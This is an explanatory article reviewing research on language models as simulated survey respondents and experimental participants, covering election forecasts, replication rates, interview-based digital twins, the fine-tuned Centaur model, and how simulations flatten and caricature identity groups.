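A model's training data may cover old surveys and elections, which makes it hard to tell whether the model is predicting their results or recalling them. Researchers could avoid this problem with the US midterm elections of November 2026 by making their forecasts before the results were known.

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 competitive Senate races. Verasight created 1,000 personas for each state, matched to the 2024 election results and to Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. It then used a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6-sol, to estimate how each persona would vote. It finalized the forecasts five weeks before the election and later compared them with polling averages from the same day.

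| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the winning margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error here is a root-mean-square error, which squares each miss before averaging and so gives large misses more weight. An error in the margin is about twice the error in one candidate's share. For example, a forecast of 52–48 for a race that ends 48–52 is off by four points on each candidate's share and eight points on the margin.

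The simulation did slightly worse than the polls, though a difference of one correct call in 14 is too small to show which method is better. Both methods overestimated Republicans on average. Subtracting each method's average lean would leave typical errors of about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls. Verasight also compared the simulated voters with subgroup estimates from the CNN Voter Poll. The simulation usually got the direction of the differences between groups right (the correlation was 0.79) but made them too small. It did worst with young people, independents and those who hadn't voted in 2024. GPT-3 had also struggled with independents, whose votes a model can't infer from their party.

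A second forecast went wrong in the opposite direction. Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, simulated voters for the House elections. They gave their personas life stories, memories of major events and, in some cases, recent news, then took them through several stages of deciding whether and how to vote. The results were more Democratic than those from personas that had only demographic facts. The polls suggested a shift in that direction, but this one was too large. The simulated Democratic lead was 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average.

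That comparison is with other polls, not the election result. If the House polls underestimated Democrats as much as the Senate polls did, the simulation's error would be about six points instead of ten. That error would still favor the Democrats, while Verasight's favored the Republicans, so a pollster could not have corrected both by subtracting the same known bias.

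## Do simulated participants reproduce the results of experiments?

Simulated participants reproduce the direction of many experimental effects, but they often get the size wrong and frequently show effects that people do not. Researchers who reran published experiments on language models found an effect in the same direction as the human one in half to four fifths of cases.

An experiment could be easier to simulate than a survey, because only errors that differ between the groups being compared distort the estimated effect. Suppose a simulation overstates support for a new tax by 12 points, both among people who have read an argument for it and among people who haven't. Its estimate of support is wrong for both groups, but its estimate of the argument's effect is exactly right.

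### Classic experiments with simulated people

Aher and colleagues ran their Turing Experiments on four classic studies. The model had to complete a written record of the experiment that identified each simulated participant only by a title and surname, such as Ms. Olson. The researchers adjusted the wording until nearly all completions were valid answers, and only then looked at the results. This kept them from choosing wording that gave the result they hoped for.

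The largest language model tested reproduced the human findings in three experiments, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones. In the first, the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other player rejects the split, neither gets anything. In the second, participants judge sentences that are grammatical but easy to misread, such as "The old man the boat". In the third, Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, an experimenter orders the participant to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks.

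The fourth study was about the wisdom of crowds. If many people guess a quantity, their average is often close to the truth because their errors cancel. But when Aher and colleagues asked for obscure facts such as the melting point of aluminum, most participants simulated by the newer models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, gave exactly the right answer (660 °C). They call this a "hyper-accuracy distortion" and suspect that post-training causes it by rewarding truthful answers, since the older models didn't show it. Pew's digital twins had the same problem with factual questions. The distortion makes simulated participants unsuitable for wisdom-of-crowds studies, which test whether people's errors cancel.

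Models can also treat a matter of opinion as if it had a right answer. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) ran studies from Many Labs 2, a project in which laboratories around the world repeated well-known psychology experiments, on GPT-3.5. They describe a "correct answer" effect, in which the model gives almost the same reply on every run to questions that divide people. If every simulated participant in both the treatment and control groups gives the same answer, the experimenter has no variation to analyze.

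### Direction, ranking, size and false positives

A simulation can get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong. Its results can also correlate highly with the human results and still show effects where people show none. The invented figures below are the effects of five messages on support for a policy, in percentage points. In this example, each experiment is large enough that a one-point effect is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce an effect that large.

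| Message | People | Simulation A | Simulation B | Simulation C | Simulation D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Correlation with people | | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Simulation A ranks the messages perfectly but triples every effect. Simulation B gets the direction of every effect and the average effect right, but a campaign that relied on it would pick message 2, the weakest of the messages that work. Simulation C has a correlation of 0.91, but it would lead the campaign to reject message 2 as harmful. Simulation D is nearly perfect, but it gives a false positive for message 1, which doesn't work.

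### Seventy survey experiments

The best-known positive result mainly concerns correlation. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with a total of 119,330 participants. The original researchers had preregistered the studies, recording their plans in advance, so they could not easily report only what worked. GPT-4 received each experiment's materials and profiles of fictional people, and predicted how those people would answer. The team then compared the simulated answers across conditions, as researchers do with real answers.

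In an earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, which means the predictions account for about 72% of the variation in effects (0.85 squared). Pooled human forecasts were about as accurate as GPT-4's. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, according to Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology.

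GPT-4's predicted effects were also about twice as large as the real ones. taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?* points out that people also overestimate effects when they forecast experiments. A researcher who plans a study for a predicted standardized effect of 0.2 when the true one is 0.1 will recruit too few people and have only about a 29% chance of detecting the effect, instead of the intended 80%. Halving every prediction would help on average, but the prediction for the next experiment may be inflated by a different factor.

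The team also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, large projects that compare many treatments at once, covering 606 effects in total. The correlations were lower than in the original 70 experiments, though still comparable to those of pooled experts. Many of the original experiments had people read something and answer questions immediately, which is close to what a language model does.

Accuracy was also somewhat higher for white and Republican samples. In Pew's survey test, however, simulated Republicans were less accurate than simulated Democrats. The two results are compatible, because a model can be wrong about what Republicans think and still predict how much a message will change their views.

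A model can also forecast an experiment's results without simulating anyone. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and 119 human experts to predict the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the actual effects at 0.89, the experts' at 0.87 and GPT-3.5's at 0.07. This was only one experiment, but it suggests that the correlation of 0.85 may come more from GPT-4's general knowledge of what tends to work than from its portrayal of particular people.

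Direct forecasts are less reliable in some areas. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a project in which GPT-4 picked the outcomes of published field experiments with roughly 78% accuracy overall, but did worse on studies that were about gender or took place outside the West.

### 156 experiments from psychology and management

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, tested more directly how often simulations find effects that aren't there, which a high correlation doesn't show. They randomly selected 50 articles from five leading journals and reran their 156 experiments on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, with as many simulated participants as the originals had human ones. In all the experiments, people read a scenario and responded to it. The researchers excluded studies that required personal memories, physical measurements or group interaction,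 so their results apply to the kind of experiment that suits a language model best.

An effect counted as reproduced if it was statistically significant and in the same direction as in the original experiment. A main effect is the effect of one factor on its own. In an interaction, the effect of one factor depends on another, as when an apology works better from a friend than from a stranger.

| | Main effects reproduced | Interactions reproduced |
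|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.7% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.6% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.2% | 62.9% |

When the original studies had found no significant effect, the models still produced one in 68% to 83% of cases. A significant result in the simulation was therefore nearly as likely when people had shown no effect as when they had shown one, so it is very weak evidence that an effect exists.

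One cause is that simulated answers vary too little. Suppose the treatment moves the average answer on a seven-point scale by 0.2, both for people and for the model, and each group has 200 members. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 2, the standardized effect is 0.1, which is one standard error from zero and not significant. If the model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, the same shift gives a standardized effect of 0.4, which is four standard errors from zero and highly significant. Cui and colleagues also found that simulated effects were two to three times as large as human ones, measured by Fisher's z, and low variation may explain part of that difference.

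Cui and colleagues suggest a more favorable reading, in which the models detect real effects that noise in the human data had hidden. Some of the original null results probably do reflect real effects that the studies were too small to find, but telling which ones requires larger studies on people.

Another possible cause is that the researchers changed the prompts for 35.3% of the studies, partly because a model had overlooked an important part of the scenario. Emphasizing the treatment in the prompt could exaggerate its effect. The reproduction rate was about the same without such changes, so they probably don't explain the successful reproductions, but they may still have inflated the effect sizes.

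All three models did worse on socially sensitive topics, including race, gender and ethics. GPT-4 reproduced 76.8% of main effects in studies without a race variable but only 41.5% in studies with one. The percentages imply that about 50 of its 454 main effects involved race, so the second figure is rough, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance alone. Cui and colleagues think post-training may be responsible, since it makes models avoid controversial answers. If so, simulations will be least reliable in studies of prejudice, where researchers need to measure people's socially undesirable answers.

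### HumanStudy-Bench

*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and got worse results. Its benchmark, HumanStudy-Bench, recreates 12 well-known experiments on reasoning, economic games and social psychology. Later human studies support the 45 hypotheses it covers, so the original findings are unlikely to be flukes.

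The benchmark gives two scores. The Probability Alignment Score (PAS) measures whether the human and simulated data support the same conclusion. For each statistical test, the researchers convert the human data into a probability π_h that the effect exists, and the simulated data into a probability π_a. In its simplest form, the score is the probability that both have an effect or neither does:

PAS = π_h × π_a + (1 − π_h) × (1 − π_a)

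If the human data make an effect practically certain and the simulated data give it a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.2. The full version of the score also accounts for the effect's direction, so a simulated effect that runs opposite to the human one scores close to zero.

The Effect Consistency Score (ECS) compares the sizes of effects. It multiplies the correlation between human and simulated effects by a factor that falls below 1 when their averages or spreads differ. A score of 1 means every simulated effect is identical to the human one. Simulation A in the invented example would score 0.33 because it triples every effect.

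Liu's team set up the simulated participants in four ways: with no role, an instruction to act as a participant, a demographic description, or a full life story. The ranges below run from each model's worst set-up to its best.

| Model | PAS | ECS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.50 to 0.59 | 0.21 to 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 to 0.54 | 0.06 to 0.15 |
| Qwen 3 Next 80b | 0.51 to 0.52 | 0.00 to 0.16 |
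| Gemma 4 26b | 0.44 to 0.51 | 0.09 to 0.15 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.43 to 0.48 | 0.10 to 0.21 |
| GPT OSS 120b | 0.36 to 0.47 | 0.04 to 0.12 |
| GPT OSS 20b | 0.41 to 0.46 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.43 to 0.45 | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.37 to 0.45 | −0.01 to 0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 to 0.44 | 0.07 to 0.23 |

Where people had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Among those in the same direction as the human effect, 54% were less than half or more than twice its size. People prefer a sure option when a choice is worded in terms of gains and a gamble when it is worded in terms of losses, but the simulated participants often preferred the sure option with either wording. In another study, students thought their peers were more comfortable with campus drinking than they were, by an average of 1.71 points. The typical simulated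 gap was 0.63 points.

Describing the participants in more detail made little difference. Adding demographics to the instruction to act as a participant raised the PAS by 0.034 on average, and life stories added almost nothing more. They improved the match on some hypotheses and worsened it on others.

Cui's rates are probably higher partly because of the choice of experiments. Most models in HumanStudy-Bench did worst on the economic games, in which participants must anticipate what another player will do, while Cui used only written scenarios. HumanStudy-Bench also tested mostly small, cheap models, so its scores may understate what the strongest ones can do, although GPT OSS 120b did no better overall than the much smaller GPT OSS 20b.

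The ranking of the models is less certain than the generally low scores. A companion paper, *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), scored the same ten models on the same 12 studies with somewhat different formulas. With those formulas, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest PAS (0.531) and Claude Haiku 4.5 the highest ECS (0.265), whereas GPT-5 Nano leads on both in the table above. The paper also estimates that a perfect repeat of the human studies would have an ECS of about 0.93, so chance variation in the human data cannot account for the low scores.

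### Did the models already know the answers?

Training text includes textbooks, encyclopedia entries and lecture notes that describe famous experiments and their results. A model prompted with Milgram's experiment can therefore reproduce the published results from that text. Researchers only need to simulate new experiments, and a model that looks accurate on old ones for this reason might fail on those.

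Aher and colleagues wrote new materials for three of their four studies, including new general-knowledge questions and a different scenario about obeying harmful orders, so that a model could not copy the originals word for word. But the new scenario may still resemble Milgram's closely enough for a model to recognize it.

Cui and colleagues argue that memorization was unlikely in their study because most of the articles are behind paywalls and GPT-4 couldn't describe them accurately when asked. Neither argument is conclusive, because abstracts, preprints and press reports are often free to read, and a model may have learned a finding without being able to say which article it came from.

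Ashokkumar and colleagues have the best evidence against memorization. They looked separately at experiments that had not been published or publicly posted by GPT-4's training data cutoff, and the correlation remained high. GPT-4 could hardly have recalled those results if OpenAI's stated cutoff date is right and no results leaked early.

GPT-4 may still have been trained on reports of many similar experiments. If a hundred earlier studies found that a certain kind of appeal raises support for a policy, it is fair to predict the same result for the next study, but a correct prediction gives little reason to trust the model on a question nobody has studied. The check also applies only to GPT-4. Newer models may have been trained on the published results of all 70 experiments, so researchers who want to repeat the test need new experiments.

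Recognizing an experiment doesn't always help a model reproduce it. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, models overwhelmingly recognized the 12 classic studies but still scored poorly. Rewording the tasks and removing identifying details changed the PAS by at most 5.2 percentage points, and scores were lowest on the best-known economic games. Recognition might even make a simulation less accurate, because a model trained on descriptions of a famous reasoning error may avoid it, as a psychology student would, instead of making it as often as ordinary people do.

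Publishing simulated results could make the problem worse. Josef Brüderl, a sociologist at LMU Munich quoted by taz, fears a degenerative process in which findings from synthetic data influence the next generation of synthetic data. A future model would then appear to confirm a result that no human participant had produced.

### Changing one detail can change the whole scene

Even a model that had memorized nothing could get the effect of a treatment wrong. George Gui and Olivier Toubia explain why in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023). In an experiment on people, random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the treatment. Changing one detail in a prompt can also change other parts of the simulated situation, because the prompt leaves most of the situation unstated and the model fills it in with whatever usually goes with that detail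 in text.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how the price of a coffee affects sales, and asks the model whether a customer buys one at $3 or at $8. The prompt doesn't say where the customer is. In ordinary text, an $8 coffee is more likely to be at an airport, where people put up with high prices. The figures here are invented:

| | Buy at $3 | Buy at $8 | Real share of customers | Share the model assumes at $3 | Share the model assumes at $8 |
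|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary café | 50% | 10% | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| Airport | 80% | 60% | 20% | 10% | 80% |

A real experiment keeps the mix of customers the same at both prices, and the higher price reduces sales by 36 percentage points, from 56% to 20%. In the simulation, sales fall only from 53% to 50%. The model correctly predicts how each kind of customer responds to each price, but a researcher relying on the simulation would conclude that price hardly matters.

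Statisticians call this confounding, because the treatment changes along with something else that affects the outcome. If *u* is everything the prompt leaves out, the experiment uses the same distribution P(*u*) at both prices, while the simulation uses P(*u* | $3) and P(*u* | $8). Assigning the prompts at random doesn't help, because the model fills in the missing details after reading the price.

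Researchers can partly fix this by stating the missing details, such as the location, the customer's income and nearby prices, and keeping them the same in both prompts. But they can't list everything that matters, and mentioning a detail draws attention to it. A simulated customer who has been told what the café next door charges will probably take it into account, even though a real one may never think about it. In Horton's hiring simulation, adding one line about the typical wage changed the result considerably.

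Gui and Toubia propose telling the model about the experimental design instead. If the prompt explains that the researcher is varying the price at random, the model is less likely to infer from an $8 coffee that the setting is an airport. But the simulated participant is then no longer blind to the design. Experimenters usually hide the design from people because those who guess the hypothesis may act to confirm it. A model given the design can just as easily produce the result the researcher seems to expect, which is closer to forecasting the experiment than to taking part in it.

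Cui and colleagues showed each simulated participant only one condition so that it couldn't guess the hypothesis. The confounding that Gui and Toubia describe arises in this design. It may have been mild in many of the 156 experiments, because a detailed scenario leaves the model less to fill in than a price alone does. It could have made some effects too large and others too small, and we can't tell which ones from the reproduction rates.

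## Does data about real individuals make the simulation better?

Data about real people makes simulated participants more accurate, but mainly on questions similar to the ones in the data. Researchers either put one person's record in the prompt to make a digital twin of that person, or train the model on thousands of people's answers. Neither method has worked as well on unfamiliar questions, which are the ones researchers most need to simulate.

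### Twins built from interviews and surveys

For *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 US adults to take part in a two-hour spoken interview. An AI interviewer followed an existing sociological script, which ranged from people's life stories to their experiences of arrest, and made up its own follow-up questions. The participants then took the General Social Survey, which has tracked American attitudes for decades, and a personality test. They also played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. To make a twin, the researchers put the person's whole transcript (about 6,500 words) in a prompt and told the model to imitate that person. They gave other twins the person's survey answers instead, or both the answers and the transcript. They always removed the survey answers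 that the twin had to predict.

No twin could match every answer, because people don't always agree with themselves. When the participants repeated the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Normalized accuracy takes this into account:

normalized accuracy = share of answers the twin matches / share the person matches two weeks later

If a twin matches 68% of a person's answers, and the person matches 80% of their own answers when asked again, the twin's normalized accuracy is 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85. The team first reported this figure in 2024. A revised version of the paper leaves out 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated interview questions. It reports 0.83 for twins built from interviews, 0.82 for twins built from surveys, 0.86 for twins built from both, and 0.74 for twins built only from demographic facts. The latest version uses Claude Opus 5.5 instead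 of GPT-4o, and its interview twins match 69.4% of answers, a normalized accuracy of 0.87.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) reported a similar figure, 88%, in *Twin-2K-500*. They asked 2,058 Americans about 500 questions on personality, reasoning ability, money and other subjects, which took each person about 2.4 hours. The twins then predicted how the same people had responded in 16 classic experiments on biases in judgment and in a study of what they would buy at various prices. The team published its data, so other researchers can build and test their own twins.

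### High scores without knowing the person

A program that has no data about a person can still get a high normalized accuracy, so a twin's score of 0.85 doesn't mean that it has captured 85% of what there is to know about someone. Suppose that 70% of people answer "yes" to a question, and that people repeat their answers 80% of the time. A program that predicts "yes" for everybody has a normalized accuracy of 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875.

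On the General Social Survey questions that Park and colleagues used, always giving the most common answer matches people 59.3% of the time, a normalized accuracy of 0.75. Using the interviews raised the match to 69.4%, a normalized accuracy of 0.87. This closed about half the gap between the most common answer and people's agreement with themselves, which is a real gain but much less impressive than 0.87 sounds.

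The baseline is also high in the Twin-2K-500 study, because its score gives partial credit. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one sixth of the scale and scores 83%. Random guessing scored 59%, while people who answered the same questions again scored 82% against their own earlier answers. Dividing the first score by the second gives random guessing a normalized accuracy of 72%.

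### New questions for the same people

Most of the Twin-2K-500 team then gave the twins a harder test. For Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 23 researchers designed 19 preregistered studies on subjects such as privacy, hiring by algorithm and sharing misinformation. They invited the original participants back, and 1,784 of them took part in at least one study. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions as each person's twin, with the person's full record in its prompt. Across 164 outcomes, the record added very little accuracy:

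| What the program knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing (GPT-4.1) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The full record improved the correlation, but a correlation can rise without the twins' answers getting any closer to the people's. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. With only demographics, both twins' ratings might be 3. With full records, they might be 3 and 5. Each twin is one point off in both cases, but the ratings from full records are in the right order. A company could learn something from such twins about which customers would like a product more, though a correlation of 0.20 is still weak.

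Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations on the General Social Survey, but they calculated each correlation across all the questions for one person. Questions differ in their typical answers, so a model that predicts the typical answer to each one gets a high correlation for nearly everybody. Peng and colleagues calculated each correlation across people for one question, which removes this advantage.

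The language model is probably not the only reason for the weak results, because individual responses to these questions are hard to predict even from 500 earlier ones. Peng's team also trained a conventional statistical model on the same records plus up to 650 people's answers to the question it had to predict. The correlation between its predictions and the actual answers stayed below 0.29. The twins, which were given no answers to the new question, did as well as this model did with about 180 people's answers.

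Researchers who only need a group's average should also be cautious. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, and Peng and colleagues calculate that surveying about ten random people would give a similar error.

### Five distortions

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* reports five ways in which the twins misrepresented people. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins also relied on stereotypes. On average, a twin with a person's full record differed from that person by 25% of the scale, but from a twin with only the person's demographic facts by 13%. Adding hundreds of the person's own answers had therefore changed the model's predictions only slightly from those based on demographics alone.

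The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Their errors also leaned in certain directions. Compared with their human counterparts' answers, the twins' answers showed more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm.

Peng and colleagues call the fifth distortion hyper-rationality, meaning that the twins showed too much knowledge and made too few mistakes. Toubia and colleagues had already seen this in the first Twin-2K-500 tests. People's estimates usually shift towards a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. But when asked how many African countries are in the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins correctly said 54, so the anchor had no effect. In another test, about 45% of people but only 4% of the twins refused a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death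 and protected against a flu with a 10% risk.

The twins reproduced the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic experiment but not in a new one. This suggests training leakage, since the classic result was probably in the model's training data.

### When a personal record helps

The latest version of Park's paper tests for the same distortions and reports more favorable results. Given only a person's demographics, Claude Opus 5.5 matched that person's answers 61% of the time and those of a generic simulation, which had no personal information, 75% of the time. Given the interview and survey answers, it matched the person 73% of the time and the generic simulation 64% of the time. The standard deviation of its answers rose from 70% to 87% of that of the human answers.

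One reason for the disagreement may be that Park's survey questions were closer to what the twins had been told. The researchers estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and give a basis for inferring about four in ten. For example, the model can infer from an interview that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Peng's studies used many new situations, for which the records contained few such clues. Newer models might also use records better, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall than GPT-4.1 when Peng's team tried them.

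Park's own results on economic games, in which people decided how much money to share with others or risk on them, support this explanation. People who describe themselves as generous in an interview may still keep the money in a game. Adding interviews and survey answers did not reduce the twins' error, and no version was more accurate than a program that predicted the average choice for everybody.

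The twins also exaggerated experimental effects. Across Park's five experiments, the typical simulated effect was 8.2 times as large as the human one for twins given only demographics, and 4.9 times as large for twins given interviews and survey answers. In one experiment, people showed no statistically significant effect, and neither did twins given interviews. Twins given only demographics showed a significant positive effect, and twins given only survey answers showed a significant negative one.

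A shorter interview might be enough for many purposes. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, the match on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. They paid each participant $60 for the interview and first round of tests, so they recommend twins when researchers will reuse the data many times. Three of them founded Simile, a company that sells simulations, after they had designed the study and collected the data.

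More data from a person won't help much if it has little to do with the new question. Pew's digital twins did poorly despite having 71 earlier answers from each panelist.

### Training on ten million choices

The second approach, fine-tuning, changes the model itself by continuing its training on a smaller, specialized set of text. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues used this method to make Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Their training data, Psych-101, consists of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, including the choices of about 60,000 participants. In one experiment, the text describes two slot machines, then lists which one the person chose each time and how many points they won. The researchers trained Centaur to predict only the people's choices, so that it would not learn to complete the instructions.

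They scored each model by the probability it gave to the choice a person made. The table shows the average scores as typical probabilities (geometric means). The cognitive models are mathematical models that psychologists built for particular tasks.

| What was new to Centaur | Centaur | Llama without the training | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| The story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
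| The task (three slot machines instead of two) | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| The subject (logical reasoning) | 19% | 15% | – |

Centaur outperformed the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. The training also helped in the three tests outside Psych-101, though two of these were close variations on experiments in that dataset.

In these tests, Centaur usually saw the person's earlier choices before predicting the next one. A researcher who simulates a new participant has no such choices to give it. Binz and colleagues therefore ran three experiments in which Centaur received only its own earlier choices. In one, it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. In another, its runs included the same mix of learning strategies as people's. These results are more relevant to simulation than the table is, but they cover only three experiments.

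### What critics found

Critics have focused on how Centaur makes its predictions. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur predicted choices better than the cognitive models even when the prompt didn't describe the task. On other tasks, Centaur did worse when the researchers removed the person's earlier choices. Patterns in those choices can help predict later ones. If people repeated their previous choice 84% of the time in a two-option task, a program that used only this pattern would match Centaur's average score, but it couldn't show how people respond to a change in the task.

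According to Neuroscience News, a team at Zhejiang University replaced the question text in some of the experiments and concluded that Centaur had probably learned answer patterns from its training data without understanding the tasks. Live Science asked Centaur's developers about these findings but had received no response when it published in May 2026. The developers' tests with new stories and tasks are some evidence against pure memorization, but Centaur could still be relying on patterns in earlier choices, which can carry over to similar tasks.

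Other critics object to treating Centaur as a model of the mind. Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Pirolli argues in *Not Even Wrong* (2025) that Centaur models behavior without cognition. He also notes that its developers originally called it the first true unified model of human cognition, then toned down the claim in the published version. This objection matters less here than the possible shortcut, because a simulated participant doesn't need to think like a person if its answers are right. But a model that reaches human answers through a different process is more likely to fail when the situation changes.

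### Does the training carry over?

Psych-101 consists largely of repeated choices in games and laboratory tasks, which are unlike opinion surveys. Other training sets are closer to social science, including SubPOP, built from opinion surveys, and SocSci210, built from social science experiments.

Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller open model, on their own participants' responses, with the interviews and surveys as background. It corrected more of the distortions than Claude Opus 5.5 did with the same background in its prompt. It typically closed 69% of the gap between the demographic twins and the human values, while Claude closed 54%. A version trained with only demographics closed 28%, so the personal information still mattered. In the economic games, however, the fine-tuned model predicted the same answer for nearly every participant. It had also been trained on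 the kinds of questions it was tested on, and Park and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can make a model worse at other tasks.

Results on unfamiliar questions have been poor so far. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 data and found no overall improvement in their 19 new studies. They also built twins on Centaur, which was trained on ten million human choices, and these did worse than the twins built on ordinary GPT-4.1. The cause may be Centaur's older Llama base model or the format of the questions.

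## Why are groups flattened and caricatured?

Language models flatten and caricature groups largely because they respond to the label in the persona prompt by drawing on what people usually write about that group. Most of what a real Catholic thinks about pensions may have nothing to do with being Catholic, but a model told little else about the person still has to produce an opinion based mostly on that label.

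### Three different faults

Flattening means that simulated members of a group differ from one another less than real members do. For example, if a researcher simulates a hundred farmers and asks about their work, all hundred might complain about regulation in much the same words. Caricature means that the simulated group shows its stereotyped traits more strongly than the real group, as when the simulated farmers complain about regulation more than real farmers do. Misportrayal means that the simulation resembles the group as outsiders imagine it. The simulated farmers might talk about sunrises over the fields, like a city dweller pretending to be a farmer.

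In this invented example, two groups of equal size rate a policy from 0 to 100, and the simulation both flattens and caricatures them:

| | Average, group A | Average, group B | Standard deviation within each group | Standardized difference | Variation explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 45 | 55 | 20 | 0.5 | 6% |
| Simulation | 35 | 65 | 8 | 3.75 | 78% |

In the simulation, the gap between the group averages triples from 10 to 30, while the standard deviation within each group falls from 20 to 8, so the standardized difference rises from 0.5 to 3.75. If each group's ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of group A likes the policy more than a random member of group B about 36% of the time among people, but 0.4% in the simulation.

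A researcher who looked only at the whole sample would hardly notice the difference. The overall average is 50 for both people and the simulation, and the overall standard deviation is 20.6 for people and 17 for the simulation, because the wider gap between the simulated groups makes up for most of the variety lost within them. Stretching the simulated answers doesn't correct them, because moving every answer 2.5 times as far from 50 restores the standard deviation within each group to 20 but also moves the group averages to 12.5 and 87.5.

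### Members, outsiders and models

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tests for misportrayal using two kinds of human answers. Some participants answered as members of a group, and others as they imagined a member would. The study had 3,200 participants and covered 16 American identities, defined by race, gender, age and disability. The questions were open-ended, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society today. Four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models) answered the same questions 100 times for each identity.

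The researchers then measured whether each model's answers were closer to the members' answers or the outsiders'. They tested four models on six measures of similarity, which gave 24 comparisons for each identity on the question about life in America. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 of the 24 comparisons for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

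On political questions, the models were again closer to the outsiders in more than half of the comparisons for non-binary people and people with impaired vision, and also for women and Generation Z, but not for White people. The pattern did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive or to reword a text more positively. On those tasks, identity made little difference to the answers of either people or models.

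Wang and colleagues found that all four models gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, such as how hard life seems for the group, 100 answers from either GPT model typically fell into only three of them. People categorized their own answers while GPT-3.5 categorized the models', which may account for part of the difference between people and models. But the measures based directly on the wording also showed flattening.

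### When the label outweighs the rest of the prompt

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, developed a way to measure caricature in written answers. They had GPT-4 write as a certain persona on a certain topic, and compared the result with two reference texts. One was on the same topic by an unspecified "person", and the other was by the same persona with no set topic. The researchers first checked whether a program could tell the persona's texts from the unspecified person's. They then measured how far the persona's texts leaned towards the vocabulary of the persona instead of the topic:

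exaggeration = (*s* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*)

Here *s* is the lean of the text being tested, *a* is the lean of the text by an unspecified person, and *b* is the lean of the text without a topic. If *a* is 0.1, *b* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.2, the score is 0.25, so the text is mostly about its topic. In simulated forum posts, the non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest scores. A simulated non-binary person asked to write about computers and electronics wrote mostly about identity.

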